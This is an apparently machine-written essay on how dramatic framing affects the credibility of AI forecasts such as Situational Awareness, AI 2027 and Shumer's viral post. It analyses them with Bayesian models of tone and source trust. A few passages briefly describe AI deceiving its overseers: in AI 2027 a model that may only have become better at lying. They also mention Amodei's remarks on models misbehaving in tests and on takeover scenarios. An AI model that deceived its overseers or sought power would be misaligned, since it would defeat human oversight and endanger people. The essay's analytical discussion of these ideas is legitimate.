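# How sensational framing affects the credibility of forecasts about advanced AI

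## Sensational framing, credibility and three widely read AI forecasts

Researchers, investors, company executives and bloggers all forecast when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach some level of ability and what will happen to people after that. Some give only a date and a probability. Others tell a dramatic story in which a few insiders already know what is coming, the change is certain and close, and machines or a rival country may end up in charge. Does the drama make readers believe a forecast more or less, and should it? The answers don't settle whether a forecast is true, since dramatic and sober forecasts can both turn out right or wrong.

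### Framing and sensational framing

Framing is the choice of emphasis and wording used to present a factual claim. A surgeon who says that 90 of every 100 patients survive an operation conveys the same fact as one who says that 10 of every 100 die. Framing becomes sensational when it heightens emotion, urgency or certainty beyond what the stated evidence supports. An alarmed tone is not sensational if the evidence justifies it, as when a neighbor shouts "fire" while smoke comes under the door. Readers who weigh the evidence for a forecast differently may therefore disagree about whether its framing is sensational, even if they agree about what it says.

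Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) presents sober and dramatic versions of the same forecast a few paragraphs apart. The forecast concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches humans across most cognitive work. In the summary of his first chapter, Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argues that the computing power behind leading AI models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that algorithms become more efficient at about the same rate. Together, the two trends multiply to something like tenfold a year. He adds "unhobbling" gains, as when developers turn a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. By his reckoning, AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, and the same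 trends should bring another jump of that size by 2027. A skeptic can question specific parts of this argument, such as whether the growth rates will hold and whether "preschooler" measures anything.

Aschenbrenner presents the same expectation very differently in the introduction. He writes that the future is visible first in San Francisco, that few people have "the faintest glimmer of what is about to hit them," and that the United States will be in an all-out race with the Chinese Communist Party if it is lucky and an all-out war if it is not. These lines give the reader a sense of who knows, how soon to worry and how bad it could get, but no further evidence about dates. He also writes that machines "will be smarter than you or I" by the end of the decade. Moving from "plausible" to "will" is more than framing, because it raises the probability and so changes the claim. Writers routinely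 change tone and probability together, which makes the effect of tone alone hard to measure.

Wording also affects specialists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, reports that framing effects can shift estimates of AGI's arrival by ten to fifteen years even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

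### Forecasts, scenarios and the trouble with "AGI"

A forecast is a claim about the future that is specific enough to check later, ideally with a date and a probability. Calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" gives a date but no probability. One reader may take the phrase to mean a 20 percent chance and another 60 percent, and if 2027 ends without AGI, an author who used the phrase can fairly reply that he never called it certain.

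A scenario is a detailed story of one way the future could go, which its author may or may not offer as a forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) offer *AI 2027*, a scenario with fictional companies and dated events, as their best guess. But each added detail makes a scenario less likely to be right in full. If a story contains ten independent events and each has a 90 percent chance, all ten happen only about 35 percent of the time. The co-author Eli Lifland acknowledged this trade-off in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he sees value in specific hypotheses even when any particular one is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues defend scenarios on similar grounds. Defense planners may argue about how likely a given crisis is, but they prepare for it without waiting for agreement. A scenario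 can therefore be useful for planning even if it is unlikely to match what happens.

Forecasts about AGI are also hard to compare because people define the term differently. The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), published the week *AI 2027* came out, calls it "a fuzzy term for human-level machine intelligence." Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can do most paid work, in many fields, at least as well as people do. A small change in the definition can move the forecast date by decades. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. Two forecasters who seem to contradict each other about AGI may therefore mean different things by it, although Sarma and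 colleagues found that plenty of disagreement remains even among people who share a definition and look at the same data.

### What a text can change in its reader

Researchers who study persuasion need to distinguish four effects. Message credibility is how believable readers find a text. Source credibility is how competent and honest they find the person or organization behind it. Belief in the forecast is the probability they give to the predicted event. Concern, or risk perception, is how likely or serious they think the danger is. It overlaps with belief, but someone who gives a catastrophe only a 5 percent chance can still be very worried about it because it would be so serious.

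Readers can judge a forecast's claims differently from its tone, its author or its value. Matt Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, predicted that AI would soon upend most office work. Two policy analysts, Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing…*, called his tone and conclusions irresponsible but accepted his account of how quickly AI can now finish complex tasks. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*, quoted a former OpenAI researcher who described people who agree with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapprove of his using them to raise money. The journalist Jasmine Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction*, doubted many of the predictions in *AI 2027* but was glad it had been written. An experiment showing that an alarming article raises concern therefore does not show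 whether readers believed the article or would trust its author next time.

### Recurring features of dramatic AI forecasts

Certain features turn up again and again, usually several to a text.

- A claim of secret knowledge is a statement that the author or a small group knows something important that the public cannot see or check. Aschenbrenner put the number of people with "situational awareness" at perhaps a few hundred, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, and counted himself among them.
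- Urgency means that the reader has to act now. Shumer told his readers that they had a brief window in which to get ahead of their colleagues, and that it "won't stay open long."
- Inevitability is the suggestion that the outcome no longer depends on anyone's choices. "The trajectory only goes one direction," in Shumer's words.
- In a takeover narrative, AI systems or whoever controls them gain decisive power over humanity. The threat may be the machine itself or a rival state that gets it first, and writers often use both. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal a leading American model in February 2027, and two months later the company's safety team cannot tell whether the successor model has become more honest or just better at lying.
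- Historical analogies recall a time when a few people saw what everyone else missed. Aschenbrenner wonders whether the AI researchers he knows will go down in history like Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller, three physicists who worked on the atomic bomb. He also invokes the first weeks of Covid, when, as Goldman recounts, he bought masks and bet on a fall in the stock market. Shumer opens with the same weeks, in February 2020.

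A forecast with these features can still be true. People inside AI companies sometimes see systems before the public does, and some opportunities to act are brief. The analogies deserve a little more suspicion, because the writer picks a case in which the alarm proved right and leaves out the false alarms.

Promises can be as sensational as warnings. Chilson and Frazier object to Shumer's "doomsday-packaging" and then write that AI "could be the greatest democratizing event of all time," adding that this is no hyperbole. They support this with five examples, including a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and a journalist who saves ten hours of work with ChatGPT. The examples may all be true, but they fall well short of supporting a claim about all of history, even one softened by "could." By the definition above, this is also sensational framing.

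### Three texts and their authors

Three forecasts from 2024 to 2026 come up repeatedly in arguments about AI hype. They differ in what they predict, whom they reached and what their authors stand to gain. An author's interest is worth knowing, but it does not reveal why the author wrote the forecast, because people often invest in or work on things they already believe in.

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* in June 2024, when he was in his early twenties. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, until the company fired him that April over an alleged leak, an account he disputes. The work runs to 165 pages and about 50,000 words, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Its main prediction is that AGI could arrive by 2027, and that hundreds of millions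 of copies could then take over AI research and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. This would lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Aschenbrenner also expects the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. According to Goldman, technology founders, investors, policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, and Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. One AI governance expert told her that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading labs and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was in packaging them.

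Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, at the same time as the essay. It buys shares in companies that would profit from an AI boom. A spokesperson told Goldman that almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth is in the fund, so he gains if investors come to share his view of AI. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. It later grew much larger, then sold most of its public holdings in a liquidity crisis in the summer of 2026. In November 2026 it still managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in the AI company Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. A friend of his at Anthropic told Goldman that he is simply investing in what he believes, while some AI safety researchers think he sold out.

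*AI 2027*, by former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, appeared on April 3, 2025. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional American company develops a "superhuman coder" in early 2027, a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, only faster and more cheaply. AI systems surpass all humans at all tasks within the year, and the plot then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The dramatic style came partly from Alexander, a well-known blogger. Kokotajlo told Sun that Alexander rewrote the scenario several times to make it more engaging, while the events remained the team's best guess.

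The title has caused some confusion about what was predicted. *AI 2027* explains, in a note added in November 2025, that 2027 was its authors' modal year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other year, and a 10 percent chance of arriving earlier. The mode is 2027, but the forecaster still thinks there is a 75 percent chance that AGI comes later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 at publication. Kokotajlo also told Sun that the chance of events unfolding exactly as written is extremely small.

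Sun describes *AI 2027* as so viral that it became an event in itself, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly recommended it. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind it, relies on donations, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. In September 2025 it reported a $1.44 million grant from that fund and $3.05 million from private donors. Its standing with donors depends in part on whether people find its forecasts valuable. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) also lists Jonas Vollmer, whose venture capital firm invested early in Anthropic, as a member of the team.

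Shumer posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X in the second week of February 2026, and Fortune ran a shortened version on February 11. He compares the moment to the weeks before Covid shut down ordinary life. He reports that AI now does the technical part of his job and says that workers in law, finance, medicine, accounting and other fields are about to go through the same thing. He attributes his estimate of one to five years to the people who build the systems. Shumer says he is not making predictions because he is describing what has already happened to him, but his claim that the same will happen to other workers is a forecast with a timeframe. He also repeats a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within the same period.

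Shumer's audience was far larger. By the morning of February 12, X's counter showed 73 million views for the post, though *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), which reports the figure, warns that the counter is not always reliable. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* puts the later total at more than 80 million. A view means that the post appeared on someone's screen, so the number of people who read its several thousand words is certainly much smaller. Shumer is co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes the AI writing tool HyperWrite, and he invests in AI. He advises readers to pay for the best AI models and use them for an hour a day. The products he names, ChatGPT and Claude, belong to other companies, but he also invites readers to follow his own account for reviews of new models.

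## What a dramatic tone should tell a reader, in theory

Someone who reads an alarming AI forecast today has to decide whether to believe it years before the outcome is known, but can recognize its tone from the first paragraph. That tone is useful as evidence only if forecasts that come true sound alarming more often, or less often, than forecasts that fail.

### Tone as a piece of evidence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns that comparison into a number. A reader begins with a prior, the probability they give a claim before looking at the new evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is one multiplication:

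new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, a reader gives a forecast a 20 percent chance of coming true, and dramatic framing appears in 60 percent of the forecasts that come true and 80 percent of those that fail. Out of 1,000 such forecasts, 200 come true, 120 of them dramatic, and 800 fail, 640 of them dramatic. Since only 120 of the 760 dramatic forecasts come true, a reader who sees dramatic framing should lower their estimate to about 16 percent. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 4 by the likelihood ratio of 60/80, or 0.75, gives the same answer, as odds of 0.75 to 4.

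A dramatic tone lowers the reader's belief by only four percentage points, even though the difference between the two rates sounds damning. A sober tone would be more informative because it is rarer. Of the 240 sober forecasts, 80 come true, or 33 percent. If the two rates were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the reader would learn nothing from the tone. If the rates were reversed, a dramatic tone would raise belief to 25 percent.

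The two rates, how often successful forecasts sound alarmed and how often failed ones do, have to come from a record of past forecasts, not from a closer reading of one text, and they hold only for a particular group of writers. In a profession that frowns on alarm, perhaps 10 percent of successful forecasts sound alarmed and only 2 percent of failed ones. An alarmed tone is then five times as common among the successful forecasts, and hearing it should raise a reader's estimate that a forecast will succeed from 20 percent to 56. Tone stops being informative if people on social media pass on only the dramatic forecasts, true and false alike, because nearly every forecast the reader sees is then dramatic.

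Tone can carry information about the facts because speakers don't pick their words at random. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, call this information leakage. People are more likely to describe a cup as half empty if it was full before. In an earlier experiment by two of these researchers, participants describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to give the number of successes if the team was strong. So a listener who thinks better of a team after hearing "30 successes out of 50" than after hearing "20 failures out of 50" is responding to real information, although the two descriptions are logically the same.

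Wording stops being informative when something other than the speaker's knowledge determines it. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who assigns descriptions at random. An editor who writes every headline in the same excited style is close to this, as is a co-author who rewrites a text to make it more engaging, as Scott Alexander did with *AI 2027*. The evidence also concerns matched pairs such as "85% survive" and "15% die," so applying the idea to alarmed prose goes beyond it. An alarmed tone mostly reveals the writer's attitude, which bears on the forecast only to the extent that the writer's alarm follows the facts.

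### After checking the evidence

Tone loses most of its value once the reader has examined the evidence directly. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about a speaker's standing. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a claim about rocks without giving reasons, a sensible listener believes the geologist far more. But once speakers give detailed reasons, with references, the listener can judge those, and it matters much less who is speaking.

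To extend the earlier example, suppose that strong evidence lies behind 75 percent of the forecasts that come true and 25 percent of those that fail. Suppose also that writers dramatize half of the forecasts that have strong evidence and 90 percent of the rest, perhaps to make up for the weak evidence. Dramatic framing then appears in 60 percent of the true forecasts and 80 percent of the false ones, as before. A reader who finds strong evidence should raise the probability that the forecast is true from 20 percent to 43 percent, and one who finds weak evidence should lower it to 8 percent. These figures are the same whether the text is dramatic or sober, because in this example tone is related to the truth only through the strength of the evidence, which the reader already knows.

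Anyone who has thoroughly checked Aschenbrenner's growth rates for computing power and algorithms can disregard his remarks about how few people see what is coming. But a reader who follows an argument without knowing what was left out may still learn something from noticing that the author seems to hurry past a gap. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) places much real argument between relying entirely on another person's judgment and being able to assess the matter oneself. A claim of secret knowledge pushes a forecast toward complete reliance on the author, because it gives the reader nothing else to go on.

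### Judging the claim and its author together

A reader in that position has two unknowns: whether the claim is true and whether the author is reliable. Each bears on the other. A trusted author makes an odd claim easier to believe, and an odd claim makes the author harder to trust. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). It needs three numbers:

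- h, the reader's prior for the claim
- r, the probability that the source is reliable
- a, the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim, whatever the truth

A reliable source makes the claim if it is true and never if it is false. An unreliable source might as well toss a weighted coin. The reader can therefore come to hear the claim in two ways. Either a reliable source makes it because it is true, which has probability hr, or an unreliable source makes it regardless, which has probability (1 − r)a. Adding them gives the total chance of hearing it:

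chance of the report = hr + (1 − r)a

Only the first way involves a reliable source, so its share of the total is the trust that remains:

trust after the report = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

The claim is true in all the cases of the first kind. It is also true in a fraction h of the second kind, when an unreliable source happens to be right:

belief after the report = [hr + h(1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a]

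In another invented case, the reader gives the claim a 5 percent chance of being true and the source a 60 percent chance of being reliable, and thinks an unreliable source would make the claim 30 percent of the time. The probability of hearing the claim from a reliable source is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and from an unreliable one 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, for a total of 0.15. Trust in the source falls from 60 percent to 0.03/0.15, or 20 percent. Belief in the claim rises from 5 percent to (0.03 + 0.05 × 0.12)/0.15, or 24 percent.

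The reader ends up believing the claim more and its author less because the 24 percent is an average over two possibilities. There is a 20 percent chance that the source is reliable, in which case the claim is certain, and an 80 percent chance that the report was noise, in which case the claim's probability stays at 5 percent. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives a result of the same form from more general axioms. A person who doubts how a piece of information came about ends up with a weighted average of the beliefs that each account of it would justify.

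A dramatic tone affects the model mainly through *a*. If dramatic claims earn attention, unreliable sources will make more of them, and each one will be weaker evidence. But if people would lose their jobs for making a claim, few will make it idly. The table changes only *a*, keeping the prior at 5 percent and trust at 60 percent.

| Chance that an unreliable source would make the claim | Belief in the claim afterwards | Trust in the source afterwards |
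|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 60% |
| 30% | 24% | 20% |
| 60% | 16% | 11% |

In the first row, trust doesn't change even though the claim was very unlikely. Under the formula for trust, a report lowers trust only if h is smaller than a, meaning that the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable source is to make it. The philosopher Lydia McGrew gives a lottery example in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (2025). A witness who tells the truth 75 percent of the time reports that ticket 1 won a fair draw of 100 tickets. The witness had to name some ticket, and a false report was no more likely to name ticket 1 than any other, so trust stays at 75 percent while belief that ticket 1 won rises from 1 percent to 75 percent. A second witness, who is just as truthful and knows nothing of the first, then says that ticket 2 won. On McGrew's numbers, belief that ticket 2 won rises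 from about a quarter of a percent to 43 percent, while trust in the second witness falls from 75 percent to 43 percent.

A precise date in an AI forecast shouldn't count against its author merely because any precise date is unlikely. A forecast that superhuman coders will arrive in March 2027 is improbable partly because it picks one month out of many. Improbability should reduce trust in the author only when it comes from a conflict with what readers think they know about the world, as it does for those who find a machine takeover improbable.

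Readers who disagree about the world will also come to disagree about how much to trust an author. Suppose a second reader trusts the source as much as the first, at 60 percent, but already gives the claim an even chance. With a still at 30 percent, the same report raises this reader's trust to 71 percent and lowers the first reader's to 20 percent. Both readers have done the arithmetic correctly. Collins and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of political polarization, since each camp discounts the people who might have corrected it.

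Their experiments suggest that people do reason roughly this way. Participants read one-line claims, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, attributed to sources such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. In a test with 131 people, expected claims raised the source's rated reliability and unexpected claims lowered it. A repetition confirmed the rise but left the fall uncertain. In a later experiment, 416 people in two samples read an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated how convincing they found a second, unrelated claim by the same speaker. Those who had read the expected claim rated the second one 0.64 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect is modest, and one-line claims about topics like cough remedies are very different from a long essay on superintelligence.

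### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, a reliable source is never wrong. McGrew objects that hardly any real source is likely to be perfect, and that a small error rate matters a lot when a claim is unlikely. If the reliable source in the worked example is wrong 5 percent of the time, belief in the claim rises only to 19 percent instead of 24. Trust in the source falls less, to 32 percent, because the reader can now attribute the unlikely claim to an honest mistake.

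The model's unreliable source is just as artificial, since real ones have motives and habits. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, counts the treatment of unreliable sources as randomizers among the model's main limitations. Under the model's assumptions, a report can never lower belief in the claim, however poor the source. A rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allows for sources that are wrong more often than chance. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer whose praise for one car makes the buyer prefer the other. If a reader thinks a source is only 20 percent likely to be reliable, and that unreliable sources make a certain claim half the time when it is false and 10 percent of the time when it is true, hearing the claim should lower the reader's belief in it from 5 percent to just under 4. In the experiments,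 people did lower their belief in a claim after hearing it from an unreliable source, which fits the rival model better.

A single number for reliability also can't show that an author knows a great deal but has an interest in one answer. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (2025) treats expertise and bias separately for political sources. The distinction fits Aschenbrenner, a former insider with a fund that depends on his forecast.

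A claim is also more credible when independent sources agree on it. In the worked case, two such sources raise belief to 65 percent and bring trust in each back up from 20 percent to 55. Agreement can even favor the odder claim. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, calls this "too odd not to be true" reasoning. Suppose two independent witnesses, each with a 60 percent chance of being reliable, pick the same culprit from a line-up. With two suspects, the formula gives 94 percent confidence that they are right. With 100 suspects, it gives more than 99 percent, because two people who are guessing will rarely pick the same person. But AI forecasters aren't independent witnesses. They read each other, and many have worked at the same few companies. Shumer took his timeframe from the people who build the systems, so a reader who treats him and them as separate sources counts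 the same forecast twice.

### Believing a forecast because it is gripping

A good story can persuade a reader who never thinks about likelihood ratios. The stolen model and the deceived safety team in *AI 2027* are easy to picture, and events that are easy to picture can seem likely, although each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. If a skilled writer can make a false forecast as absorbing as a true one, being absorbed has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the reader should adjust their probability only for the evidence in the text.

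In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander defends people who resist arguments they can't answer. He writes that he has never heard a coherent case against the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, yet has never met anyone who fully accepts it. He finds that reluctance commendable, even in the smartest people he knows, and suspects that taking ideas seriously is a disaster for anyone who isn't very good at judging them. The same concern applies to long technical forecasts. A lay reader who finds no flaw in an argument about algorithmic efficiency would probably have found none in a bad argument either, so not finding one is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

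Readers who resist being persuaded by a story will sometimes reject a correct argument. A story can also give readers good reasons to change their minds. Suppose someone gives a loss of human control almost no chance because they can't see how a coding assistant could lead to it. They learn something when an author lays out a path with no obvious gap. The steps in that path should persuade them, rather than the suspense. A rough test is whether a dull half-page summary of the same steps would have changed their mind as much.

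### Rejecting a forecast because it sounds like science fiction

The opposite mistake is to treat a claim's style as a refutation. Novelists and filmmakers have covered machine takeovers so thoroughly that any forecast of one would almost certainly sound like science fiction, whether or not it was accurate. The resemblance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means it provides almost no evidence for or against the forecast.

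A reader may still have good reasons to give a takeover a low prior, because it has never happened and would require several uncertain steps. But those reasons belong in the prior. A reader who starts at 5 percent because the idea is outlandish, then lowers the estimate again because it sounds outlandish, has counted the same objection twice.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei criticizes the dramatic style of some AI warnings but also warns against judging claims by their style. He complains that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Only the lack of evidence bears on whether those voices were right. He objects to the language on political grounds, saying it caused a backlash.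 Later he argues that an AI system might conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to exterminate humanity. He concedes that such possibilities may sound far-fetched, but replies that AI models have already misbehaved in similar ways in tests, and that conclusions people would rather not face are no "less real" for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Amodei uses the word "doomerism" as a slur. A label like that invites readers to dismiss everyone who shares a conclusion because some of them express it badly.

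There is a reasonable case for dismissing outlandish claims. Readers have little time, can check almost nothing themselves and see far more predictions of catastrophe than catastrophes. McGrew discusses a version of this argument by the philosopher Robert Fogelin, who imagines a man named Henry with an endless supply of stories about meeting celebrities. Each story is only mildly surprising, but as they pile up, the listener stops believing any of them. Fogelin thinks the listener is right, whoever is telling the stories. The joint model partly supports him. In it, a first claim with a prior probability of 5 percent rises to 24 percent when the source asserts it, but trust in the source falls from 60 percent to 20. A second, unrelated claim with the same prior then rises only to about 9 percent. Long AI scenarios contain many surprising claims, so a reader may reasonably grow less convinced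 as the scenario goes on.

McGrew answers that testimony can strongly support an improbable claim even while trust in the witness falls. The probability of the second claim still nearly doubled, so the reader has no reason to treat it as refuted, and a 9 percent chance of a disaster is usually worth looking into. Fogelin's rule, if followed strictly, would also prevent a reader from ever learning from other people that something extraordinary was about to happen.

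### When a calm tone misleads

Readers who treat an alarmed tone as a sign of what an author believes will treat a calm tone the same way. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this to argue against understatement. Soares recalls a dinner where he urged the guests to tell an elected official what they really feared from AI. The boldest answer was that future systems might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start wiping people out in as little as three years.

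Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that, by his description, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One of its drafters thought a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought the bill was too mild. He argued that people who believed AI might kill everyone would hardly ask for annual paperwork, so politicians took the bill for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He admits that the outcome fits both explanations and so isn't evidence for one over the other.

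His positive evidence is thin and consists mostly of praise for a book he co-wrote and was promoting. This includes strong endorsements from five of the seven national security professionals he thinks the authors approached. Most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment.

Climate science has a longer forecasting record. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argue that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and demands more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year. The panel's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59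 centimeters by 2100, leaving out possible rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets because the available models handled them badly. Some scientists soon published estimates as high as two meters. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses about future climate were often worse than the figures in the panel's reports.

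A reader who took those reports' restraint as a sign of accuracy would have expected too little sea-level rise. The researchers also describe why restraint appealed to scientists. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell." The researchers ask what scientists are preserving their credibility for, if they won't use it to warn people about real hazards.

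The pattern has exceptions, such as the panel's first report, which overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. Brysse and colleagues also looked at only a handful of reviews. The pattern doesn't carry over easily to AI either. Professional caution may well hold back a scientific panel, but a blogger, a fund manager or a company founder can gain a great deal from attention, and readers have no reason to assume that they understate what they expect.

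A reader can ask directly whether alarming words fit the evidence, without treating either alarm or calm as the safe choice. In *The new climate discourse*, Risbey (2008) compared terms such as "catastrophic," "rapid," "urgent" and "irreversible" with the scientific findings they described. He noted that each term is imprecise but, according to Brysse and colleagues, found their use reasonable.

Soares also separates tone from content. In a footnote, he defines cowardice as leaving out the content of one's beliefs, and he grants that an arrogant or overconfident manner can annoy people and cause a backlash. An author who puts the chance of human extinction at one in five can say so in a flat tone, so that readers who distrust drama have no reason to discount the estimate because of its tone.

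## Close readings of forecast texts: secret knowledge, inevitability and takeover

A forecast's claim is easy to separate from its tone when the forecast is one line long, but harder in a long essay, where part of the argument can lie in who appears in the story, what the author treats as settled and which alternatives never come up. Scholars call the systematic study of such choices discourse analysis.

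### How discourse analysis works

In a close reading, an analyst asks of every passage who acts, who is left out, which words make an outcome sound natural, and what the author gains if readers accept the picture. In September 2024, for example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, summed up the technical history of today's AI as "deep learning worked." Deep learning is the method of training large neural networks on data. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) points out how much this summary omits. Researchers argued over rival methods, companies chose among them, and investors paid enormous sums. Without those people, the result reads like a law of nature. Barkett wrongly calls the phrase a passive construction, but is right that the people are missing.

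Barkett acknowledges that his method can't show how audiences respond, so it can't establish whether readers conclude that nobody chose to build AI. Finding that out takes experiments, surveys or interviews. Discourse analysis also can't test whether a forecast is true, since someone describing a genuinely unstoppable change might use the same words. And two analysts may disagree about what a passage does, which a close reading by one person can't reveal.

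### The awakened few and the growing child

A self-described AI pessimist published a long critique of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in 2024, soon after the essay came out. The critic put most of the technical objections in footnotes and focused the main text on Aschenbrenner's storytelling, believing it was the main reason the essay was persuasive.

Aschenbrenner writes that "before long, the world will wake up," meaning everyone outside his few hundred insiders. The critic compares this to the way conspiracy theorists explain why most people reject their theory. If skeptics are asleep, their objections only show that they haven't woken up, and no one needs to answer them. The critic also rejects the comparison with the physicists of the atomic bomb, because the Manhattan Project was a single organized effort to build a weapon, while thousands of people in universities and competing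 companies around the world work on AI.

Aschenbrenner's essay also presents China as a national enemy, warning that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." In the critic's reading, the essay hardly mentions Europe and portrays China mainly as a thief of American discoveries, although China has many excellent researchers of its own. This portrayal requires China to be capable of taking over the world but unable to invent the technology itself.

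The critic considers the story of a child growing up more important than either of these. Aschenbrenner's chart labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and ends with an automated AI researcher in 2027. Nobody has to explain how children grow up, so the labels make the next step look natural. But a preschooler can learn almost anything, including how to do AI research, and GPT-2 had no such ability. Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers of 2027 to have it, so the most important skill must emerge somewhere between GPT-2 and 2027.

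A reader might object that GPT-4 failed at things any high schooler can do. Aschenbrenner answers that the raw intelligence is mostly there but the model is "hobbled," for instance because it can't use tools properly. The critic calls this a "soft retreat" from the claim that the model is at the level of a smart high schooler to the weaker claim that it would be if someone removed its handicaps. Readers of the chart take away the stronger claim, but Aschenbrenner has to defend only the weaker one. The critic also asks why, if AI research is as straightforward as Aschenbrenner says, ten thousand copies of a high-school-level model weren't already doing it.

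Readers who replied to the critique also found weaknesses in it. The critic had dismissed Aschenbrenner's "orders of magnitude," or tenfold increases, as a made-up unit. One reader answered that computing power is measurable, and that researchers can measure improvements in algorithms by how much less computing power is needed for the same result. Only the "unhobbling" gains are hard to measure, as Aschenbrenner admits. Another reader complained that the critique relied on "vibes" and gave no argument that AGI was far away. This is a little unfair, because the passage about learning is such an argument. But the reader was right that a bad argument for a forecast doesn't make the forecast false, so AGI could still arrive in 2027 even if Aschenbrenner's case for that date fails.

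The critic's technical doubts have also held up unevenly. In 2024 the critic saw step-by-step reasoning and tool use as ways to get slightly more out of a model. The coding agents that Shumer described in February 2026 use both to write a program, open it, click through it and fix what doesn't work. The critic also saw no technical route to automating AI research. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* notes that Anthropic's developers now use its model Claude to help write the software for new versions of the model, but calls removing humans from the process entirely "a big if." The criticism of the soft retreat has held up better because it concerns how Aschenbrenner argued, not what models can do.

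The critic worried mainly about credibility, arguing that AGI already sounds outlandish to most people, so a writer who borrows the storytelling of propagandists gives them an easy excuse to stop listening. The critic thought Aschenbrenner was sincere but expected his essay to hurt the cause of AI safety. The critic's only evidence for this prediction about readers was a personal reaction. One commenter unintentionally added a little more evidence by admitting to not having read the critique but faulting it for the phrase "made-up unit," which suggested an author who was either "not terribly technical" or nitpicking. Another commenter feared the opposite effect, that readers who feel they are learning a secret will be less inclined to check the technical argument. Experiments on secrecy can help show which effect is larger.

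### When a forecast becomes a matter of survival

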